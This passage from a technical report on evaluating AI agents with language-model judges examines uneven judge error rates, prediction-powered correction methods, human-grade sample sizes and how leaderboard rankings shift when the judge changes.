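| SWE-bench Verified | fixes by 35 coding agents for 250 software issues | the software's own tests | 3 of 3 |
| τ-bench | 155 customer-service tasks, four attempts by each of two agents | final state of the shop's or airline's database | 4 of 4 |
| AgentRewardBench | 1,106 runs by four web-browsing agents | expert annotators | 5 of 15 |

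In total, 12 of the 22 tests rejected equal treatment. H1 required at least half of a dataset's language-model judges to reject it, so H1 failed on AgentRewardBench. One of the 15 evaluators there uses fixed rules, not a language model. A fourth SWE-bench judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts partway through, and Li reports its results separately.

#### Does it change which agent looks better?

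H2 predicts that uneven errors distort comparisons between agents, and that a developer who relied on the judge would make different decisions from one who saw the true outcomes. Li chose 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents in advance and compared each pair using three judges, for 60 comparisons in total. Uneven error was detectable in 32 of them. With a simulated judge whose errors didn't depend on the agent, it was detected in about 1 percent of comparisons.

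The errors affected the decisions less. The judge and the tests led to different conclusions in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge declared an upgrade that the tests couldn't confirm, and in three it missed a real one. The simulated judge with even errors disagreed with the tests more often, in about a third of cases, because even errors shrink every gap and hide real improvements. No judge confidently preferred an older version that the tests showed to be worse.

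H6 helps explain this. It predicts that judges accept more of the failures of stronger agents, and on SWE-bench they clearly did. A judge's leniency toward an agent's failures, relative to other agents' failures on the same tasks, correlated with the agent's true success rate at an average of 0.82 across the three judges. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2 percent of one agent's failed fixes and 69 percent of another's. In a follow-up with eight agents built on different software, the average correlation was 0.94. H6 also predicts that J falls as agents improve, and it did in both groups.

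In the example with X and Y, the weaker agent benefits. When the judge is lenient toward the stronger agent instead, the gap between their scores widens, which tends to make readers overconfident in a correct ranking rather than produce a wrong one.

On τ-bench, a judge did produce a confident reversal by wrongly rejecting successful conversations. In the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71.1 percent of the time and GPT-4o 62.0 percent, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. It rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations across the two domains. Nearly a third of its explanations cited a rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke that rule in every conversation, but the official scoring ignores it. A judge of written findings could make a similar error if its prompt asked it to grade scientific quality as well as whether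 the finding matched the planted effect, and one agent habitually left out its sample sizes.

#### Carrying error rates over from an earlier agent

Li also corrected each newer agent's score with the error rates measured on the older one. On SWE-bench this made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. On AgentRewardBench it rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points, and on τ-bench it roughly quadrupled.

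Uneven errors explain only part of this increase. Dividing by a small J also magnifies random noise, and the SWE-bench judges had median J values of only 0.19 to 0.38. In simulations where judge errors were the same for every agent, the correction made the average error 1.7 times as large. The observed factor was 5.2, so most of the increase remains after allowing for noise. The increase also varied by judge. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the tasks it completed.

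The SWE-bench tests are imperfect. A separate model, GPT-5.5, reviewed 175 fixes that had failed the tests but that most judges accepted, and considered 23 percent of them correct. These disputed cases were no more common among stronger agents, so they probably don't explain H6, but no human engineer has checked them yet.

### Would judges of written findings do the same?

Li's agents write code, browse the web or serve customers. Nobody in these studies graded statements about planted effects, so applying the results to written findings is an inference. The formula applies to any judge that accepts or rejects, but the problem may be larger or smaller for written findings. The SWE-bench judges had no reference solution, and judges usually do better with one. Some patterns also differed between Li's datasets. Web-agent judges were more likely to accept a failure if other agents had solved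 the same task, while coding judges were less likely to.

Judge errors could plausibly differ from agent to agent because agents vary in how much they write and in whether they hedge or commit to numbers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges recognized 84 to 88 percent of successes among the shortest runs but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest. Length may not be the cause, but if judges also overlook correct findings in long reports, they will underrate the agents that write them.

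Li tested one suspected cause by showing judges the coding agents' final messages along with their fixes, but this didn't measurably lead the judges to accept more failed fixes. That is mildly reassuring about DiscoveryBench, whose judge can see an agent's description of its workflow.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is the closest case to grading written findings. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points in different peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 other pairs, which assumes that the rates stay constant, and they list that assumption as a limitation. If only one pair in ten truly matched, a false-positive rate of 3 percent would make about a quarter of the reported matches false.

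Correcting an agent's score on planted effects with the judge's error rates from the altered-statement test would also apply those rates to findings they weren't measured on. So someone has to grade a sample of each agent's actual findings to measure the judge's error rates for that agent.

### Combining a few human grades with many verdicts

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use such a sample to test whether a model meets a required standard. They write the method in terms of failure rates, but it works the same way for successes. Suppose the builder wants evidence that more than 25 percent of Y's findings are right. People grade 200 of them, find 70 right and 130 wrong, and estimate that the judge accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 15 percent of the wrong ones. The judge alone grades another 1,000. The test then has three steps:

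1. Convert the standard into a reported score. An agent that was right exactly 25 percent of the time would get 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25, or 33.75 percent.
2. Add a margin for chance, covering both the judge's 1,000 verdicts and the uncertainty in its error rates. For a 5 percent risk of passing an agent that doesn't meet the standard, the margin here is 4.8 points.
3. Pass the agent if its reported score exceeds the total of 38.6 percent. Y passes with 41.25.

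The method assumes that the human-graded findings and the judge-graded ones are random draws from the same agent's output, and that the human grades are correct. It also needs a fairly good judge; otherwise the builder would do better to use the human grades alone. *Noisy but Valid* requires J² to exceed a minimum that depends on the agent and the standard. In this example, J² for Y is 0.5625 and the minimum is 0.556, so the judge adds almost nothing. For X, J² is 0.72 and the minimum is 0.24, so the judge helps a lot.

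Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate the two error rates at all. It measures how far the judge's score is from the human one on the sample and subtracts the difference from the judge's score on everything else. If the judge accepted 83 of the 200 findings and people accepted 70, the judge was 6.5 points too generous, and Y's score becomes 41.25 − 6.5 = 34.75 percent. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

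score = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the rest − judge's score on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The builder picks the value that gives the least uncertainty, so a poor judge gets little weight.

PPI works with any pattern of judge errors, provided the sample is drawn at random from the findings it corrects. If the builder corrected Y's score using X's findings, where the judge is one point too harsh, Y's score would become 42.25 percent. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of PPI also require choosing the sample without regard to earlier results. A builder who grades only the findings that look doubtful will get a biased correction unless the method accounts for how they were chosen.

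In Feng and colleagues' experiments, which used toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety data, PPI usually detected acceptable models more often than their own method. They prefer their method because it shows which kind of mistake the judge makes. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ with separate samples for each model ranked the models correctly, but it put Gemma 13 to 15 points ahead when the true lead was 4.8. Both judges were so poor at grading Gemma that no method worked well.

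### How many human grades?

Lee and colleagues report that about 200 human grades are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but their example is unusually easy. The judge accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and the uncorrected score is also 30 percent, so the corrected score is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, provide formulas for the uncertainty of each method and prove that PPI's is smaller than the inverted formula's in large samples. Applied to agent Y, they give the number of human grades needed to measure its score to within 5 points either way, with 95 percent confidence:

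| Method | With unlimited judge verdicts | With 1,000 judge verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 350 | 350 |
| Inverted formula, Y's own error rates | 310 | 925 |
| PPI | 200 | 315 |
| PPI++ | 165 | 195 |

With 1,000 verdicts, the inverted formula needs far more human grades than using no judge, because dividing by J also magnifies the sampling error in the judge's score. PPI++ reduces the number of human grades needed by close to half.

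The saving is smaller when the aim is to tell two similar agents apart. The best design is to grade both agents on the same tasks, but similar agents succeed and fail on mostly the same ones, and only the tasks where their results differ help distinguish them. With 80 SWE-bench tasks graded for both agents, PPI++ narrowed Li's intervals by 5 percent, from 14.9 to 14.2 points, while ordinary PPI widened them to 19.8. On AgentRewardBench the saving was 13 percent.

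Li calculates how many true outcomes a builder needs to compare two agents that are five points apart and have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap within a pool of 300 tasks, the builder needs true outcomes for 217 tasks without a judge, or 202 with a judge as informative as the typical one on AgentRewardBench. To show that the gap would hold on future tasks, the builder needs 778 without a judge, or 613 with one. By the same formula, to detect such a gap within OpenHypBench's 351 planted effects, a builder would have to check about 240 effects by hand without a judge, or about 225 with one.

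Even those numbers may be too low, because the formula treats every planted effect as independent, but OpenHypBench's effects come from only 15 tables. An agent that misreads one table may miss several effects at once. Ameur and colleagues simulated a similar situation with eight equally good coding agents and 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, 19 percent of simulations produced at least one false claim that agents differed. When they treated each repository as the unit of analysis, the rate fell to 3.5 percent.

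## When a change of judge changes the ranking

As the previous section showed, a judge whose errors differ between agents can put the worse agent first. One way to look for this on a real leaderboard is to give the same outputs to a second judge and compare the rankings. In published tests, the second judge usually keeps strong agents ahead of weak ones but often reorders agents with similar scores, which sometimes changes the winner. None of these tests graded findings against planted effects, so they are only indirect evidence about that kind of grading.

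### Five judges, nine chatbots

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports the least stable rankings. Han and Kim used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where a person asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. Five language models judged the same pairs of answers, each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If a judge chose a different chatbot the second time, Han and Kim recorded a tie. They ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes.

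They preregistered the study, fixing their predictions and methods before collecting the main results. They predicted that judges would often disagree with individual votes (a median Cohen's kappa below 0.6) but still rank the chatbots much as people did (a median Kendall's tau above 0.8). The judges did often disagree with the votes, with a median kappa of 0.217, but their rankings matched people's less closely than predicted, with a median tau of 0.667.

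| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

A random ranking would reverse 18 of the 36 pairs on average, so Luna did little better than chance. Replacing Flash-Lite with Luna would reverse at least 13 pairs. The majority vote did worse than the two best judges because the other three can outvote them.

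Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have hurt its performance, but Haiku also ran without reasoning and was one of the two best judges. The kappas also make all the judges look somewhat worse than they are, because Han and Kim left out comparisons that people had called a tie. The judges still returned ties 12 to 22 percent of the time, and each of those counts as a disagreement.

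The task also differs from matching a finding to a planted effect, because a Chatbot Arena vote records one person's preference, and a judge that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. Han and Kim suggest that the larger models may give more weight to correctness than voters do. A judge of findings has a reference sentence to compare against, so its verdict depends less on taste, and these results probably overstate how much a change of judge would matter for grading findings.

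#### Which chatbots did the judges favor?

The judges' preferences help explain why some rankings held up better than others. Han and Kim gave a chatbot 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and measured how far each judge's scores differed from the voters'. Luna scored Anthropic's three chatbots 0.245 higher than voters did. Voters had ranked those three last, so Luna's higher scores moved them past chatbots that voters preferred. Opus and Sonnet also favored Anthropic's chatbots and ranked one of them, Claude Opus 4, fourth instead of seventh.

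Flash-Lite and Haiku were also biased, but toward Google and OpenAI, whose four chatbots were the voters' top four. These biases widened the gaps between chatbots without changing their order much. Some of the apparent bias may come from noise in individual votes, which pulls the human scores toward 0.5 and would make a more consistent judge appear to favor the best chatbots.

#### When two judges agree

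Han and Kim also tested whether a conclusion is more reliable when a judge from a second company gives the same result. They used the 23 pairs of chatbots for which human votes showed a clear winner.

| Judges | Pairs with a clear winner | Same winner as the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

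Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna filtered out most of Luna's mistakes but left 15 of the 23 pairs undecided. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree changed nothing, because both got the same pair wrong. Without the human votes, nobody could tell whether requiring agreement had filtered out mistakes or the judges had made the same ones.

Agreement between judges can hide a serious mismatch with human grades. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models grade office work such as slides and spreadsheets from images of the pages. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.87 over 1,428 cases. But when people graded 24 such outputs, their scores correlated with the main judge's at −0.26. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the judge could recognize good slides.

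### Studies where the order mostly held

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on continuing other people's half-finished research projects. The judge checks about 16 yes-or-no items per task, such as whether a repaired training program still uses the loss function from the reference paper. Two judges, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen, gave the same verdict on 92.76 percent of 9,874 items, with a kappa of 0.717.

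On the 20 tasks that all the judges covered, the two rankings of seven models had a Spearman correlation of 0.964, which means that two adjacent models swapped places. GPT-6.1-Sol came first under both judges and under the benchmark's original judge, a GLM model.

The judges differed mainly in strictness. Of their 715 disagreements, 648 were items that DeepSeek failed and Qwen passed. Qwen's overall pass rate was therefore 5.9 points higher, which is more than the gap between any two neighboring models in the main results. If the extra passes had gone to only some of the models, they could have rearranged most of the table. The ranking barely changed, so the extra passes must have been spread across nearly all of the models.

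The correlations above are for a score that gives partial credit for each item passed. Under a stricter score, where a model has to pass every item in a task, a disagreement about one item can change the result for the whole task. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.90 under the stricter score, compared with 0.95 under partial credit.

#### Judges chosen for their fit to people

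*DSAEval* (2026), which is closer to this report's subject, gives agents 641 data-science problems and has a judge model grade their reasoning, code and final results against a reference answer. To choose judges, the researchers had three PhD candidates grade all 641 outputs from one agent, Gemini 3 Pro. The mean squared error against the human consensus was 0.86 for GPT-5.1, 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.53 for Doubao-Seed-1.8, so the researchers dropped Doubao.

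The two remaining judges' rankings of 13 agents had a Spearman correlation of 0.945 and a tau of 0.846, so they disagreed on the order of 6 of the 78 pairs. Both judges had already passed a check, so this result doesn't show what would happen with a judge picked at random.

It also doesn't show that Doubao would have ranked the agents differently. A judge that marks every answer 2.1 points too low has a squared error of about 4.5 but still puts the agents in the right order. Squared error combines this uniform strictness, which doesn't change a ranking, with errors that can. The human grades also covered only one agent, so they couldn't show whether a judge favored some agents over others. That matters because the top agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, comes from the same company as one of the judges.

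### Studies with mixed results

In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested agents on moderation cases in copies of Reddit and Wikipedia and on fraud cases in an online shop. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the agents' written reasoning against a list of known facts, a task similar to grading findings. The researchers then replaced it with GPT-5.1 for 20 tasks of each kind and compared how the two judges ranked eight models.

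| Tasks | Rank correlation between judges | Range of the models' reasoning scores in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.92 | 10 to 34 percent |
| Wikipedia | 0.68 | 31 to 43 percent |
| Shop | 0.62 | 24 to 39 percent |

Sakib and colleagues ran the second judge twice and reported the higher correlation in each case, so these figures somewhat overstate the agreement. Even 0.62 isn't strong evidence that the judges agree, because two unrelated rankings of eight models would correlate at least that well about one time in 20.

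The paper's explanation is that Reddit cases come close to a yes-or-no check, such as whether the reasoning names the forum that organized a group attack. Shop cases involve trade-offs between refunding, banning and monitoring a customer, and two competent judges can weigh those differently. That is plausible, but another possible cause is the spread of scores, shown in the last column. The models' scores were more spread out on Reddit, with two models well behind the rest, and judges can more easily agree on an order when the differences are large. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

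#### Disagreement caused by a narrow range of scores

*FORCE-BENCH* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's benchmark for finance agents, used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the same answers. The two judges ranked the answers almost identically on factual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.944. On citations in questions about public companies, the correlation was −0.056, which looks like complete disagreement.

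But both judges gave those citations an average of about 0.99 out of 1. When nearly every answer gets full marks, the order depends on a few small deductions, and the correlation is a poor measure of whether the judges agree on quality. Pauli and colleagues attribute the low correlations to Opus's narrow range of scores.

They also conclude that the ranking of agents is robust to the choice of judge, but this experiment can't establish that because all the answers came from one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It does suggest that the choice of judge doesn't explain Haiku's low accuracy score. GPT-5.2 scored Haiku's accuracy only 0.037 lower than Opus did, far too little to account for the 0.36 by which Haiku trailed Microsoft's agent. The ranking on clarity is less certain, because GPT-5.2's scores were 0.10 to 0.13 lower than Opus's, while Microsoft's agent led the runner-up, GPT-5.5, by only 0.09.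 If Opus raised GPT-5.5's clarity score more than that of Microsoft's agent, the order could change.

### A high correlation can hide a new winner

A rank correlation covers the whole table, so a change at the top has little effect on it when there are many agents. This table gives Spearman's rho between two judges' rankings when everyone else stays in the same order:

| Number of agents | Top two swap places | Winner drops to fourth |
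|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 13 | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.999 | 0.995 |

With 25 agents, a second judge could rank the first judge's winner fourth and the correlation between their rankings could still round to 1.00. DSAEval's two correlations are both consistent with a disagreement like this.

*GAUGE* (2026) reports a real case involving 25 customer-service agents. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, rated how satisfied the customer should be, while a program checked whether the agent had completed the task. The judges' rankings correlated with the program's at 0.84 or higher, but both judges put GPT agents in the top three places, while the program's ranking put Claude Opus 4.6 first. Bias toward a judge's own company alone doesn't explain this, since one of the judges is a Claude model. The difference may not be a mistake, because an agent can please a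 customer without completing the task. Still, someone using the leaderboard to choose one agent would choose differently depending on whether the ranking came from the judges or the program.

### What makes an order fragile

Whether a change of judge changes the ranking depends mostly on how far apart the agents are in quality. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that judges' rankings match human rankings much less well when the systems are close in quality. It also found that a judge's accuracy on individual answers doesn't always predict how well it ranks systems.

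DSAEval's two judges differed by about one point on a typical output. If those differences were random, they would average out to less than 0.1 points over 641 tasks. That is enough to reorder GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7, which were 0.014 points apart, but only a judge that systematically favored another agent could overturn Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead of 0.25 points. Adding agents to a leaderboard tends to create more small gaps that a change of judge could reverse, even while it makes the overall correlation look better.

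#### How much the rubric leaves open

Judges can also disagree because the rubric leaves a question open. On DiscoveryBench, finding C (the wrong size) earns 0 if the judge counts size and 100 if not, while finding E (the vague one) earns 50. Suppose two agents each report 100 findings, with 30 exactly right and 30 completely wrong. The other 40 are like C for agent P and like E for agent Q.

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
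|---|---|---|
| Judge that ignores size | 30 + 40 = 70 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Judge that counts size | 30 + 0 = 30 | 30 + 20 = 50 |

Both judges follow the prompt and are perfectly consistent, and neither favors an agent, yet each puts a different agent ahead by 20 points. Grading more findings wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The benchmark builder has to decide whether effect size counts and state that decision in the prompt.

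DSAEval has a milder version of this. Its judges ranked agents almost identically on reasoning (0.984) and code (0.978) but agreed less on final results (0.907), where the rubric covers numbers, interpretation and charts and accepts valid alternatives to the reference. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge less freedom over what to accept in answers to open-ended business questions. Experts list the acceptable ways to solve each problem, about 13 per task, and write separate checklist items for each one. The judge picks the approach that best matches the agent's and applies only the items for that approach.

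The scoring rule can matter more than the judge. Sakib and colleagues also removed partial credit from the scoring of their models' final decisions, which doesn't require the judge. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.94 on Reddit but only 0.58 in the shop and 0.33 on Wikipedia. Under the old rule, some models had often received 0.8 of a point for choosing a cautious action, such as passing the case to a person.

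A leaderboard can also look robust because the judge affects only part of the score. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalized assistants, found that its main ranking of 11 models changed little under two other judges, while its ranking on answerable questions changed more. A program scored the unanswerable questions by keyword, so the choice of judge did not affect them.

### Has anyone tried this with planted effects?

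No published study seems to re-rank different agents on DiscoveryBench or InsightBench under a second judge. The HypoBench and OpenHypBench papers each report agents' scores from a single judge.

The closest attempts don't show whether changing the judge changes the ranking. InsightBench compared two judges on only one agent, and in the GenoMAS re-run of DiscoveryBench, Liu and colleagues couldn't get a second judge to work. InsightEval uses two judges, but Zhu and colleagues average their ratings, which hides whether the judges agreed. Publishing each judge's ratings separately would let readers compare the two rankings without any extra judging.

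Of the other studies, DiscoveryBench seems the one to check first. Its top agents are about three points apart and its rubric has a vague middle grade, so a different judge could easily change their order. On OpenHypBench, HypAgent leads Claude Code by a wide margin and the judge affects only recall, so a new judge would have to treat the two agents very differently to reverse their order.

### What a leaderboard should report

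A leaderboard should give the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, including whether reasoning was on, as well as its name, because companies update and retire models. Sahu and colleagues chose a judge with public weights for this reason. When using such a judge isn't practical, the builder can publish every finding with its verdict, so that others can regrade the same outputs years later. Han and Kim released all their verdicts because their five judges may eventually disappear.

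Evaluators should repeat runs of both the judge and the agents. When Han and Kim ran their judges three times on the same comparisons, Flash-Lite's verdicts never changed, while Luna gave three identical verdicts on only 81 percent of comparisons. Agents can vary more. On ARE-bench, GLM-5.3-Flash passed every item on 30.7 percent of tasks, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points between runs, so its 2.7-point lead over Kimi-K3 is weak evidence that it is the better agent.

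Reporting this variation in points helps, because a high stability score can still mean a sizeable spread. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026) grades scientific charts from 0 to 10 and reports a stability score above 0.92 for every judge. By the paper's formula, a stability of 0.92 corresponds to a typical standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

A second judge from another company costs little. Han and Kim spent about $157 on some 60,000 verdicts. The leaderboard should show both judges' scores side by side, so readers can see whether the second judge is stricter with everyone or only with some agents. Two judges can make the same mistake, though, so a second judge doesn't replace human grades.

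#### Intervals and ties

An interval on an agent's rank shows how much its position depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. The usual method is the bootstrap. For OpenHypBench, a program would draw 15 tables at random from the 15 in the benchmark, allowing repeats, and rank the agents on that selection. After 1,000 draws, an agent's interval is the range that covers the middle 95 percent of its ranks. Drawing whole tables instead of single effects accounts for the dependence between effects in the same table, but with only 15 tables the intervals will be rough.

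Here is how the results might look for four invented agents on a benchmark with 300 independent tasks:

| Agent | Score, judge 1 | Score, judge 2 | Rank interval, both judges | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 42 | 36 | 1–2 | 1 (tied) |
| Q | 41 | 38 | 1–2 | 1 (tied) |
| R | 31 | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 22 | 19 | 4 | 4 |

Judge 2 scores every agent lower, which doesn't by itself change the ranking. It also puts Q ahead of P, but the gap is small under both judges, so the two agents share first place. R is clearly third with either judge.

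A simple rule is to call two agents tied unless both judges score the same one higher and the 95 percent interval for the difference in their scores excludes zero for each judge. Under this rule, P can tie with Q and Q with R even though P is clearly better than R. No single set of shared ranks can show this, so the leaderboard should also include the pairwise comparisons.
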